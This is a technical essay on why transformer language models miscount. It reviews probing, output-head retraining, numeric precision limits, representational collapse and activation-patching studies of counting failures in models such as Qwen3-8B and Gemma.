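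Almost any two directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles, however. Take a random vector v of length 1 in d dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The cosine between v and a fixed direction is just v's coordinate along that direction, so its typical (root-mean-square) size is

$$\sqrt{\frac1d}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}}=\frac1{64}\approx0.016$$

for Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions. Garcia's average is what two unrelated directions would give, and Garcia's own random baseline is similar, at 0.013. The small cosine is evidence that nothing has aligned the digit rows with the probe. It isn't evidence of a special obstacle.

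Garcia replies that the cosine is larger for information the model does express. A probe for the token the model is about to write has a cosine of 0.115 with the output head. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the cosines with the output head's rows for A, B, C and D are between 0.31 and 0.48. These comparisons make some misalignment plausible.

Garcia's cosines don't show how much alignment counting requires. In one experiment, Garcia retrained the digit rows on counting examples. Accuracy reached 51.5%, but the cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, so the retrained rows would still be nearly orthogonal by Garcia's standard.

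A simple formula shows why the cosine can stay small. Suppose the logit for digit k depends on the count c as

$$k\,c-\frac{k^2}{2}=\frac{c^2}{2}-\frac{(c-k)^2}{2}$$

The first term on the right is the same for every digit, so the digit closest to c always gets the highest score. For this to work, each row must respond to the count slightly more strongly than the row for the digit below it, and the rest of the hidden state must supply the fixed offset −k²/2. The steps between rows can be small if the hidden state moves far enough as the count rises. An average of absolute cosines doesn't measure the size of these steps or how far the hidden state moves.

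Sunnam and colleagues also find, for single-digit counting in six models, that the digits' weights in the output head are orthogonal to the part of the hidden state that carries the count. They then used probes to help train a correction to the output head that changed about 0.001% of the model's parameters. In the best case, this raised accuracy by 80% while preserving general abilities.

### Retraining nine rows

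Garcia's main repair retrains only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 weights. The rest of Qwen3-8B stays as it was. When the model had to choose among those nine digits, accuracy rose on all four tasks:

| Task | Before | Nine rows retrained | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Letters in a word | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
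| Items in a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

For letters and lists, the final hidden state must contain nearly everything needed to choose the right digit. But the nine retrained rows amount to a nine-category linear probe inside the model, so their success mostly confirms what a separate probe would show.

For objects in a passage, the retrained rows work well at the ends of the range and badly in the middle:

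| True count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after retraining | 92% | 100% | 80% | 51% | 40% | 37% | 31% | 49% | 72% |

A simple explanation for the low scores is that a middle digit competes with close neighbours on both sides, whereas 1 and 9 have a neighbour on only one side. Garcia attributes the scores to competition from spaces, line breaks and other common tokens, but that can't explain these figures, which compare only the nine digits.

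With the retrained rows, the model scored 0% when it could write freely. It tends to begin with something like "Let's see, I need to count", so no digit comes first and the new rows have no effect. Forcing it to write a digit brought accuracy back to 59.2%. The 0% score therefore results from how the model starts its reply and is weak evidence about its count.

The same problem affects the original failure. Before any retraining, a non-digit token ranked first on all 600 test prompts. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in free generation on these passages ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% across Garcia's test setups, depending on the prompt format and how much the model could write. On more natural counting questions in its usual chat format, the model was right 88.7% of the time and the probe 96.3%, a gap of about 8 points rather than 85.

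### Retraining attention

Garcia's other repair does work in free generation. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W in place and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds a correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Garcia applied this to the matrices that produce the queries and values in every attention layer, training 7.67 million weights in total. Five runs on a mixture of object counting, letter counting and addition averaged 83.1% accuracy, ranging from 71.5% to 89.0%. Three runs on object counting alone reached 94.5% to 97.0%, up from 7.2% before training.

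Garcia argues that the new attention weights carry an existing count to the output more effectively, but they may also have improved the count itself. In the last layer, the probe's R² rose from 0.974 to 0.998, which for counts of 1 to 9 means the typical error fell from about 0.4 items to 0.1. Another of Garcia's tests suggests that the count needed little improvement, since a nine-way classifier could identify it from the last layer without error even before the model was trained on counting examples. That training can change both the count and how it reaches the output, so the higher accuracy alone doesn't show which one caused the original errors.

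Such a repair also seems to work outside attention. In a single-run comparison, training only the MLP blocks brought accuracy to 96.0%, while changing the queries and values brought it to 63.5%. After the MLP training, the right digit still ranked 3,384th when Garcia applied the output head at the end of the prompt, so a repair can succeed without producing the alignment that Garcia considers the key to the problem.

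The diagnosis applies only when the model has worked out the answer before it begins to write. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, Garcia's probes detected almost no trace of the answer at that point, and retraining the nine rows helped very little.

### From short lists to long rows

Qwen2.5-32B's errors at 11, 13 and 15 items are the most plausible cases of a model holding the right count but failing to output it. The probe can usually read the right count, and the correct second digit scores highest in the middle layers. Accuracy also recovers at the next even number, and the 85% accuracy at 14 items would be unlikely if the model had become unable to represent the count at 11.

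The same pattern makes these errors a poor guide to failures on long rows of items. Dai and Fan's models count reliably up to some length, often several dozen items, and then fail at nearly every length beyond it. A preference for even numbers can't produce that collapse. Misaligned rows for the digits 1 to 9 can't explain it directly either, since a model that correctly answers 46 and 50 can already write both digits of 60.

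A probe's success on short lists is also weak evidence about longer ones. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen2.5-32B on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. Its average estimate stayed at about 9.9 whatever the true count, and none of its estimates rounded to the right number. The probe did better at filling a gap between counts it had seen. When they trained it on every length except one, it was right more than 70% of the time when the missing length was 11, 12, 13 or 14.

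Longer rows also require more precision. An estimate that is usually within one item may be enough to choose between 8 and 14, as in Llama-3.2-3B, but it can't distinguish 50 from 51. To find out whether the model still holds an exact count in a long row, researchers need to train probes on rows of that length and test them at lengths where the model no longer counts correctly.

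## What limits does the transformer design place on counting?

The transformer's design places some limits on counting, whatever a model has learned. Researchers have derived several of these limits mathematically and tested them in networks small enough to train from scratch. The results explain why exact counting is hard for a transformer, but they are much less useful for predicting where a particular model will start to miscount.

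### Why identical items need a marker

Because an attention head computes an average, identical items alone can't give it a total. If the input contains only "a"s, and every "a" enters the first layer as the same vector, each has the same value vector v and the head's output is

$$\sum_{j\le n}\alpha_j\,v=v\sum_{j\le n}\alpha_j=v$$

for any number of items. The MLP block receives the same input at every position, so the hidden states are still identical when they enter the second layer, where the same thing happens again. Adding more layers therefore doesn't help.

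Adding position information to the token vectors solves this problem by making the vectors differ. Many current models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This changes how strongly tokens attend to each other but doesn't change the values, so the head still returns v.

Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained small transformers to give the running count at every item in a sequence. With rotary encoding or no position information, the models were right 2% of the time, even at lengths they had trained on. Repeating one number at each of 50 positions would give the same score. With three other schemes that write the position into the token vectors, the models were right 100% of the time at those lengths.

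A real prompt contains other tokens, such as the instructions, and any of them can act as a marker. If a head spreads its weight evenly over n items and one marker with value vector m, its output is

$$\frac{m+n\,v}{n+1}=v+\frac{m-v}{n+1}$$

The marker's weight, 1/(n + 1), now depends on the count.

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) found that trained networks use a start marker when they have one. Their one-layer models received ten symbols from an alphabet of 32 and had to report how often each symbol occurred. For a shorter sequence such as A, B, D, D, B, B, the right output would be 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. When a special token marked the start, attention compared each symbol with the others, and the weight on the start token varied with the symbol's count. The best such model reached 99.9% accuracy with only two hidden units in its MLP block. Changing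 the start token's contribution to the MLP block's input changed the predicted count.

Without a start token, models with standard attention came close to 100% accuracy only when the hidden state and the MLP block both had more than 32 dimensions. Behrens and colleagues show that a network of that size can solve the task by using attention to average the symbols and a separate MLP unit for each symbol in the alphabet. An average gives only proportions, so three B's among ten symbols give the same 0.3 as six among twenty. The method therefore works here only because every sequence has the same length.

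### Where 16-bit numbers run out

When the row grows by one item, the marker's weight falls by

$$\frac1{n+1}-\frac1{n+2}=\frac1{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

This gap shrinks with roughly the square of the count. Computers also store numbers with limited precision. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent only certain values:

| Items | Marker's weight | Gap to the next count | Spacing of bfloat16 values there |
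|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0076 | 0.00049 |
| 50 | 0.0196 | 0.00038 | 0.00012 |
| 189 | 0.0053 | 0.000028 | 0.000031 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0.000004 | 0.000015 |

The first neighbouring counts to share a stored value are 189 and 190, whose weights both round to 172/32,768. At 500 items, about four neighbouring counts share each value.

This calculation illustrates a mechanism and doesn't predict any model's capacity. In float16, the other common 16-bit format, numbers have 11 significant binary digits, so neighbouring counts first round to the same value past 1,400 items. But if the network adds the marker's weight to a number slightly above 1, where bfloat16 values are 0.0078 apart, this can happen from about ten items. A model can also combine several heads, or carry a running count from item to item, as Qwen2.5 7B seems to do on short lists.

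A trained head also doesn't have to weight all tokens equally. If the marker gets as much weight as 50 items combined, its weight in a row of 50 is one half, and the next item lowers it by 0.005. This drop is 13 times the gap in the table, which makes the count easier to distinguish from noise of a fixed size. The larger drop doesn't help with rounding, because the spacing between stored values is also larger for larger numbers.

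Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 can count up to about 210 items, which is in the range where different values become identical in bfloat16. This is probably a coincidence, since Dai and Fan found that the same model reaches only 31 when section signs separate the items.

### Turning the weight into a number

The network still has to convert a weight of 0.0196 into the answer "50". *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses this step for a slightly different task, counting how often the last token occurs in a text of n tokens. In one of the paper's solutions, the last token attends only to copies of itself. If there are c copies, each receives a weight of 1/c, and the MLP block has to compute c from 1/c.

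They prove that the number of hidden units this requires grows in proportion to n. An MLP block with ReLU units can approximate the curve only with straight segments, and each segment stays accurate to within half an item for just a few counts. But MLP blocks in large models have thousands of units, so this requirement alone wouldn't prevent these models from counting 50 items.

A language model may not need this conversion at all, because it chooses among number tokens instead of computing a value. If x is the marker's weight, the output head can give the number k the score

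$$\frac{2x}{k+1}-\frac1{(k+1)^2}=x^2-\left(x-\frac1{k+1}\right)^2$$

As in the earlier formula for single digits, the closest match gets the highest score. Here that is the number whose expected weight is nearest to x. This takes one row of weights per number and no wide MLP block, which is consistent with Behrens and colleagues needing only two hidden units. Precision then becomes the difficulty. At 50 items, the correct answer's score is only 0.00038², or about 0.00000014, higher than the score for 51, so the network needs very large weights to separate the two reliably.

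### Vocabulary size and the width of the hidden state

Yehudai and colleagues focus mainly on how the size of the vocabulary, m, compares with the number of dimensions in the hidden state, d. If d is at least m, each token in the vocabulary can have its own dimension. Averaging the token vectors then gives each token's share of the text, and multiplying by the text's length gives exact counts.

If the vocabulary is larger than the vector dimension d, some pair of token vectors must have a nonzero dot product. With at least 2d tokens and vectors of unit length, some pair's dot product must have an absolute value of at least 1/√(2d − 1), which is about 0.011 when d is 4,096. Suppose a text contains 10 copies of one token in that pair and 90 of the other. Using a dot product to count the first token gives 10 plus or minus 90 × 0.011, so the count is off by about one. Yehudai and colleagues show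 that, in the worst case, this error grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length.

They also derive a lower bound that doesn't depend on the counting method. For a network with L layers and H attention heads per layer, there is a text with N copies of one token, followed by a final token, on which

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \frac N2-\frac{(HK_1K_2)^L\,R}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

R is the maximum length of a token vector, and K₁ and K₂ limit how much the value matrices and MLP blocks can amplify differences. The proof takes the two tokens whose vectors are closest together. It compares N copies of the first with N copies of the second, each followed by the first token. The right answers differ by N, but the inputs are so similar that a network with limited amplification must give similar outputs. At least one output must therefore be far from the right answer.

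This formula gives almost no information about crowding in current models. It puts the closest pair within 2R/(m^{1/d} − 1) of each other, but any two vectors of length at most R are already within 2R of each other. The formula improves on that only if the vocabulary has more than 2^d tokens. A model with 4,096 dimensions would need more than 2^4096 tokens, whereas real vocabularies have at most a few hundred thousand. At realistic sizes, the bound shows only that the network must amplify differences more as the count grows.

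The other main lower bound is for a harder task, finding how often the most common token occurs. In a one-layer network, d × heads × bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of m and n. The reason can be seen in a text made of two halves, neither of which repeats a token. The highest count is 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't, so attention has to carry enough information about the first half to check every token in the second. But with 4,096 dimensions, 32 heads and 16 bits, the product is already about two million.

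The experiments are more informative about small networks than the bounds are. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Errors rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than guessing the average, and wider models reached that point at larger vocabularies. The researchers call this a sharp transition where the dimension d equals the vocabulary size m, although they also describe the decline as steady. Extra layers and heads delayed the decline.

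Yehudai and colleagues also tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on lists of up to 30 numbers. Qwen2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, whose training data included a lot of code, mathematics or synthetic logic, made much smaller errors than Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the architecture, not the training data, but such large differences between models with similar designs suggest that training matters a great deal. The lists contained only two to eight different numbers, so the results don't cover vocabularies larger than d.

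Crowding is even less likely to explain the row of "a"s, which contains only two kinds of token, the letter and the comma. A hidden state with thousands of dimensions can easily keep two vectors apart.

### Hidden states that converge over repeated tokens

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove a result that does apply to repetition. They compare a text with a copy that repeats the last token once more. As the text gets longer, the final hidden states of the two versions become arbitrarily close, which they call *representational collapse*. At some length, rounding makes the states identical, and the model has to give both versions the same count.

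In the marker example, adding one item changes the head's output by (v − m)/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which approaches zero as the row grows. The proof shows that this difference also approaches zero after each later layer.

The proof assumes that the token vectors stay within a fixed size, that the extra token repeats the last one, and that the influence of position fades to zero with distance. The last assumption is doubtful for rotary encoding, as Barbero and colleagues acknowledge. They found the same convergence with rotary encoding and three alternatives, but they tested a single untrained layer with random queries and keys. A trained network might learn to avoid this convergence. The theorem also gives no particular length at which counting must fail.

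Measurements on Gemma 7B, a trained model, are more persuasive. Barbero and colleagues asked it to count the ones in a row of ones, then repeated the prompt with one more digit in the row. At about 50 digits, the difference between the two final hidden states was close to the limit of the number format's precision. With random digits, the difference became that small only in longer rows. When the task was to copy a row of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

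The problem also affects tasks other than counting. When Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row reached around 300 digits. A hint that the last digit might not be a 1 helped considerably, so the length of the row wasn't the only cause.

Barbero and colleagues suggest limiting attention to a window of recent tokens to keep the weights from becoming so small. That should help with copying, but it could make counting worse. Once a row of identical items is longer than the window, a head near the end of the row can attend only to those items and has no marker to compare them with.

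### Counting beyond the trained lengths

A network that can count in principle may still not learn a rule that works for longer rows. Chang and Bisk note that RASP, a programming language that imitates transformer computations, treats the length of a text as a basic operation. RASP calculates the length by averaging a first-position marker over the whole text and dividing one by the result, as in the worked example above. Their experiments test whether trained transformers learn anything this general.

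Adding the number sequence "1, 2, 3, ..." to the training data didn't help. The models learned to recite it perfectly but scored 0% on rows longer than those they had trained on. Chang and Bisk then started each row with a number k and had the models count on from k + 1, so that they practised with large numbers but never saw a long row. They also tried counting several symbols separately and counting modulo 10, which gives only the last digit. These are the accuracies of four-layer models beyond the trained range:

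| Position scheme | Counting on from k | Several symbols | Modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 100% | 12% |
| Sine waves | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned vectors | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotary | 99% | 53% | 12% |
| Single number | 84% | 98% | 12% |

No scheme does well on all three tasks. Rotary encoding does best at counting on from k, where the starting number can serve as a marker, and worst with several symbols. Models with rotary encoding or no position information also scored 12% on the modulo 10 task at the lengths they had trained on, presumably because there was again no marker. The table gives the best of five training runs, so typical results are lower.

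Older recurrent networks, which update a single state at each token, generalised on every task. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV, which can process many tokens in parallel during training, did worse. These results support the idea that counting is easier for a network that can add one at each step. A transformer can build on an earlier result only in a later layer. This restriction matters even more for tracking objects that change places.

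Large language models are trained on texts far longer than the rows they can count, so unfamiliar positions probably don't explain why they fail at 50 items. Their training data may still contain few long rows with the exact count stated.

### Which failures fit these limits

That models eventually lose count fits the theory, and so does one effect of the separator. Dai and Fan's six open models did worse when spaces replaced the commas, although this halved the number of tokens per item. If the length of the text were the main problem, fewer tokens should have helped. The result fits better with Barbero and colleagues' finding that commas keep hidden states apart:

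| Open model | Comma | Space | Section sign (§) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 75 | 33 | 61 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 26 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 20 | 71 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 42 | 29 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 13 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 11 | 8 |

The last column is much harder to explain. A section sign separates the items just as a comma does, but it raises gpt-oss-120b's capacity by about half and cuts gpt-oss-20b's to a seventh. The marker calculation depends only on the number of tokens, so one symbol should work as well as another. The models must have learned something about these particular symbols.

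Loss of resolution also predicts the wrong kind of error. A network that can barely distinguish neighbouring counts should get the last digit wrong first, while the tens and hundreds stay correct. Gemini 3.7 Flash's missing hundreds show the reverse pattern. So do 11 of Gemma 4 26B's 49 wrong answers, which were exactly ten too low. Those 11 errors can't come from a slip in written reasoning.

Accuracy also collapses too suddenly for noise in the marker's weight to explain. If that noise stays constant, the error in the count grows with the square of the row's length. Even at that rate, and assuming normally distributed errors, GPT-5.4's accuracy would fall from 80% to 20% over about 255 additional items, but the actual drop took only 11.

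Limited numerical precision is least able to explain errors on short lists. Venkatesh ran all five models in bfloat16, and three of them failed at ten items, where the gap between neighbouring weights is still about 15 times the spacing of the stored values. A steady loss of resolution as lists grow also cannot explain why Qwen2.5-32B does worse at 11 items than at 12, or why models of similar design prefer different wrong numbers.

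## Why does exact counting collapse beyond a certain length?

Most models go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong within a few dozen items, whereas limited precision should make their counts drift gradually. In the first version of their counting study, *Language models fail at extended rule following*, Dai and Fan (2026) proposed that this happens because a model has a finite set of internal states that stand for counts. On their account, the model moves through these states as it reads the items and guesses once it has used them all.

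This is like a child counting on their fingers, who can get to ten exactly without a method that would work for eleven. If models count this way, their count-like states should stay distinct up to the limit, and beyond it their hidden states should contain little information about the number of items.

### What happened inside Gemma 3 27B

Dai and Fan looked for these states in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model made its first error at 27 items. Soon after that, it began repeating a few answers, such as 60 and later 100, for many different lengths.

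Dai and Fan fitted a straight line to the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, using only rows that the model had counted correctly. At each of four layers, the readout rose steadily with the count until the model began to fail, and then the relationship disappeared. They concluded that the model's internal count had collapsed along with its answers.

That conclusion is justified only if the probe works on every row that still carries a count. It may not, because it was trained only on shorter rows. The hidden states for longer rows could keep changing in a direction absent from its training data, as with the probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on short lists. The boundary at the 27th item is also doubtful, because the later version of the study puts this model's capacity at 36.

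In a second measurement, Dai and Fan fed in the correct answer token by token and recorded how far each correct token's logit exceeded its strongest competitor's. This margin shrank sharply near the boundary and could turn negative beyond it. The shrinking is more informative than the negative values, because a model that counts with a set of distinct states should keep the correct answer well ahead until the last state. The negative values add nothing new, since a model that always picks the highest logit gives a wrong answer exactly when the margin falls below zero. The same applies to the later version's finding that the margin turned negative at the first error in all six models tested.

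No single sparse autoencoder feature grew steadily with the count. The features most strongly related to the count rose and fell along the row, much like the ones that track line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the letter or separator changed, the hidden states still moved along some of the same broad directions, but different features were active. The model therefore doesn't seem to have one abstract counter that works for every symbol.

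### Moving the count between rows

Dai and Fan also patched hidden states from rows of 1 to 26 items into a row of ten. Replacing the states of all the items strongly affected the answer in the middle layers, around layer 31. Replacing just the final token's state affected the answer only in late layers, from around layer 51. The count apparently builds up across the items before it reaches the final token.

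The rows had different lengths, so the researchers stretched or compressed the patched states to fit ten positions. If the other row had 14 items, for example, the second position received a blend of 56% of the second item's state and 44% of the third's. These blends still changed the answer strongly, which is easier to explain if the states lie along a continuous path than if each count has its own separate state. But all these rows were short enough for the model to count, so the experiment doesn't show what goes wrong with longer ones.

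Finally, Dai and Fan tried to correct the model's answers on rows it had miscounted. In 40 trials, they moved the final token's hidden state along the fitted line to where the true count should be, but this didn't reliably restore the right answer. They concluded that the count past the limit was "no longer available in a decoder-usable form", which leaves open whether the count was lost or was still present but unreadable to the output head.

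### Do models guess past the limit?

The figures in Dai and Fan's first version suggest that many models keep a rough count well past the point where they stop being exact. The later version accepts only exact answers, but the first counted a length as within a model's capacity if the average error was below 5% on 16 rows with lengths within 20% of it.

| Model | Average error below 5% up to | Exact capacity |
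|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 112 | 101 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 352 | 518 |

A model that gave the same number for every row around a given length would have an average error of about 10%, so passing the looser test requires some information about the row. GPT-5.4 evidently had such information at nearly three times its exact capacity. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the exact test at greater lengths than the looser one, probably because a few huge errors can greatly raise the average error even when most answers are exact. The two versions used different output limits, so small differences between the columns mean little.

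Some open models miss by very little just past their capacity. On rows up to 25% longer than the model's capacity, Llama 3.3 70B was within one item of the right count 88% of the time and Qwen3.6 35B was 80% of the time, compared with only 26% for Gemma 4 26B. That range covers fewer than 20 lengths per model, but it is enough to show that Llama and Qwen are still tracking the count closely there rather than guessing.

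### Reading the count in six models

For the later version, Dai and Fan probed six open models at four depths, from about a quarter of the way up to the last layer. Past each model's capacity, the estimate from the earliest of these layers kept rising in five of the models, at 0.3 to 0.5 of its former rate. At the last layer, the estimate fell in all six, by 0.33 to 1.69 for every item added. The layers in between gave mixed results.

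This differs substantially from the paper's first version, in which the linear signal disappeared at every layer. Dai and Fan now describe what remains in the early layers as a weakened signal of magnitude rather than an exact count. Past the capacity, rounding the estimate gave the right number at most 11% of the time, less often than the models' own answers were correct.

The estimate at the last layer falls at least partly because the probe fails to extrapolate, so the fall does not by itself show that the model loses the count before the output. Llama 3.3 70B's estimate also falls, over nearly the same lengths at which its answers are almost always within one item. By the last layer, the hidden state largely reflects the token that the model is about to write, and a line fitted to the tokens for 1 to 32 may not fit the tokens for 33 to 40.

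The early layers also seem to represent a count as a smooth magnitude rather than an exact number. When Dai and Fan tried to read the last digit from these layers, they got a neighbouring digit 27% to 79% of the time, as one would expect if similar counts have similar states. Digits became easier to tell apart in the second half of the network, where the models seem to turn the magnitude into a specific number.

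### Editing the final token

The later version also gives a possible reason why the first version's rescue attempt failed. Dai and Fan's edits along the count direction almost never changed the answer, even in rows that the models could count, although one edit covered 57% of the distance between the states for two real counts. Extreme edits occasionally changed gpt-oss-120b's answer, but always to the same number rather than the intended one.

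If this edit also has no effect on the answer when the model counts correctly, its lack of effect on longer rows shows only that the output doesn't depend on that direction, and isn't evidence that the count has disappeared.

To find out what the output does depend on, they copied parts of the final token's state from one row to another. In the last layer, copying the whole state transferred the first token of the other row's answer in all 20 trials for each model. Copying everything except the count direction worked just as well, and copying only the count direction never worked. The count direction accounts for only 3% to 9% of the squared difference between two states, so copying everything else still transferred nearly all of that difference.

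A more selective test copied only the part of the difference that lies along the output head's directions for the answer tokens, and this was enough to transfer the answer in five of the six models. The rest of the difference, between 74% and 99% by the same measure, transferred nothing. This result is partly true by construction, since moving along those directions changes the logits of those tokens. But Dai and Fan found the same pattern when the models copied a number from the prompt or looked one up in a short list. Counting therefore shares its final route to the output with other tasks, and a general fault in that route should impair copying as well as counting.

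They also blended the last-layer states of two counts in varying proportions. The answer switched from one number to the other when the blend was about half and half, and in 72 of 79 pairs, no number in between had the highest logit. This sudden switch probably comes from how the last layer represents number tokens, not from how the model counts, because it happened at about the same point when the models were copying or looking up a number. The result is therefore not strong evidence for separate, finger-like states.

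### Shifting the count across the row

Since the count builds up across the items, Dai and Fan next edited it in the items' hidden states. They ran each model on a row about 25% longer than its capacity and recorded the path these states followed along the row. Then, in a shorter row, they replaced the count-related part of each item's state with the part belonging to a count up to eight higher or lower. The edit began a quarter, half or three quarters of the way along the row and continued to the end.

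If the answer depends entirely on these states, shifting the count by four should change it by four, a slope of 1. As a control, they moved the states by the same amount in a random direction. The table gives the layer with the largest effect in each model:

| Model | Layer | Slope within capacity | Random direction | Slope past capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
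| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

In the first three models, the answer moved part of the way toward the shifted count. This is much better evidence that the models use these states than a probe can provide. The edit had no effect at the earliest layer tested, presumably because later layers could recompute the count from the row. It also had no effect once the answer had formed at the final token.

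The other three models hardly responded to the edit. They may use the count at a layer that wasn't edited, or get it by a route that the edit doesn't affect. Either is quite possible, because Dai and Fan tested only four layers in networks of up to 80.

Past the capacity, the shift had almost no effect in any model. This is consistent with the count being lost. It is equally consistent with the items still encoding the count but nothing passing it on, because changing the count would then have no effect either.

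Another experiment helps separate these possibilities in one model, Gemma 4 26B. Dai and Fan took rows that were too long and compressed the path so that the last item's state matched the largest count the model could normally handle. The model then answered with that smaller number. Its route from the items to the answer must still have worked, which suggests that the problem was in the states for the later items. This is the best support I know of for something like running out of fingers, though the other five models didn't respond this way.

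The items' states continue to change past the capacity. A probe trained on all positions in these long rows predicted the running count with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99. Over rows this long, that is precise enough to estimate the count roughly but not to give it exactly, and the probe could be relying on position rather than a count.

### Large counts lie closer together

*Count Me If You Can*, by Bai and Mehrotra, describes a different kind of breakdown in two models with around 30 billion parameters. The paper compares the average hidden state for each count. Small counts formed a clean path of well-separated points, while large counts were compressed, spread over more dimensions and became unstable near the output. Neighbouring large counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than neighbouring small ones.

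A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the average states for neighbouring counts are a distance d apart along a line, and that each actual state differs from its average by bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. The noise could come from anything unrelated to the count, such as the wording of the prompt. If the model picks the nearest average, its accuracy is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

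where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If accuracy is 99.9% for small counts, it drops to 73% when the states are three times closer and to 42% when they are six times closer. Crowding of the size that Bai and Mehrotra measured could therefore turn a model that is almost always right into one that is usually wrong, without any state running out.

They also found that a linear readout could still recover the count when the model answered wrongly. Dai and Fan's probes were almost never exact past the capacity, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two may be compatible. If large counts spread into new dimensions, a probe fitted only to small counts will miss much of the change, while one also fitted to large counts can use it.

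Bai and Mehrotra attribute part of the failure to MLP blocks in the late layers. Suppressing these blocks improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20% and preserved it on small ones. Ait Hou and colleagues had less success with a similar repair on short lists, which corrected some of Qwen2.5-32B's errors but broke a larger number of correct answers. The gain of at most 20% suggests that interference from the late layers is only part of the problem.

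### Running out, crowding or failed delivery

There are now three explanations for the collapse. The states may run out, they may crowd together until noise confuses them, or the count may survive without reaching the output. The third has some support on short lists, where Venkatesh and others could read the right count behind a wrong answer. The explanations predict different things about long rows:

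| Explanation | How sudden is the failure? | Answers 100 too low | Effect of the separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| States run out | Sudden, at a fixed count | Only if the model reuses its states in cycles | Large if each symbol has its own set of states |
| States crowd together | Gradual, with near misses first | No, the last digit should fail first | Some, if the symbol changes the spacing |
| Count isn't delivered | Depends on what blocks it | Possible if something overwrites one digit | Changes the answer but not the internal count |

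The suddenness of the collapse is the hardest part to explain by crowding. For accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%, the spacing between neighbouring counts has to shrink about fivefold relative to the noise. Among the models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, the typical one lost this much accuracy while the row grew by about a tenth. If the spacing shrinks as a power of the row's length, that power would have to be about 17. It would be 31 for GPT-5.4 and over 4 even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which declined most gradually. The gap between the attention weights that a single marker token gets at neighbouring counts shrinks only with the second power. A 3- to 6-fold difference in spacing between small and large counts is about the right size, but almost all of it would have to arise near the length where accuracy collapses.

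Crowding might cause a sharper failure if the model is also biased towards certain answers. Suppose the logit for 60 has a small fixed advantage. When the states are well separated, this changes the answer only for counts very close to 60. If the spacing shrinks by some factor, the range of counts for which the model could wrongly answer 60 grows by the same factor. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't fit Gemma 3 27B very well. That model apparently jumped from correct answers in the twenties to 60, although 30 and 40 are also round numbers and much closer.

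A limited supply of states explains a sudden failure more naturally, but it should also put the limit in the same place every time. Repeat scans of the same model often give different results for individual lengths near the boundary. The near misses from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 35B also count against this explanation, because a model that had run out of states at 32 shouldn't be able to tell 34 from 39.

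None of the three explains the missing hundreds without an extra assumption. One possible assumption, based on the finger analogy, is that the model reuses a set of states every 10 or 100 items. Someone who counts past ten on their fingers has to remember how many times they have used both hands, and if they forget one round, their total will be ten too low. A model could lose track of a round in the same way and still get the last digit right.

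Dai and Fan found signals at the final token that repeat every ten counts, and tested whether models use them by rotating them to represent a different last digit. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the intended digit. The models therefore don't seem to use those signals at the final token. The test doesn't rule out a repeating count among the items, where the total first forms.

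Failed delivery could produce errors of a hundred if a late component changed only the first digit. This is less likely given what happens when models write numbers as words. Gemma 4 26B was exactly ten too low in 11 of 49 errors when it wrote digits and in 14 of 42 when it wrote words. A component that favours particular digit tokens shouldn't cause the same error in "forty-two", so the model probably loses the ten before it chooses how to write the number. There is no internal evidence about errors of a hundred, because the six open models that Dai and Fan probed have capacities of only 32 to 75, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which does lose hundreds, is closed and writes out reasoning before it answers.

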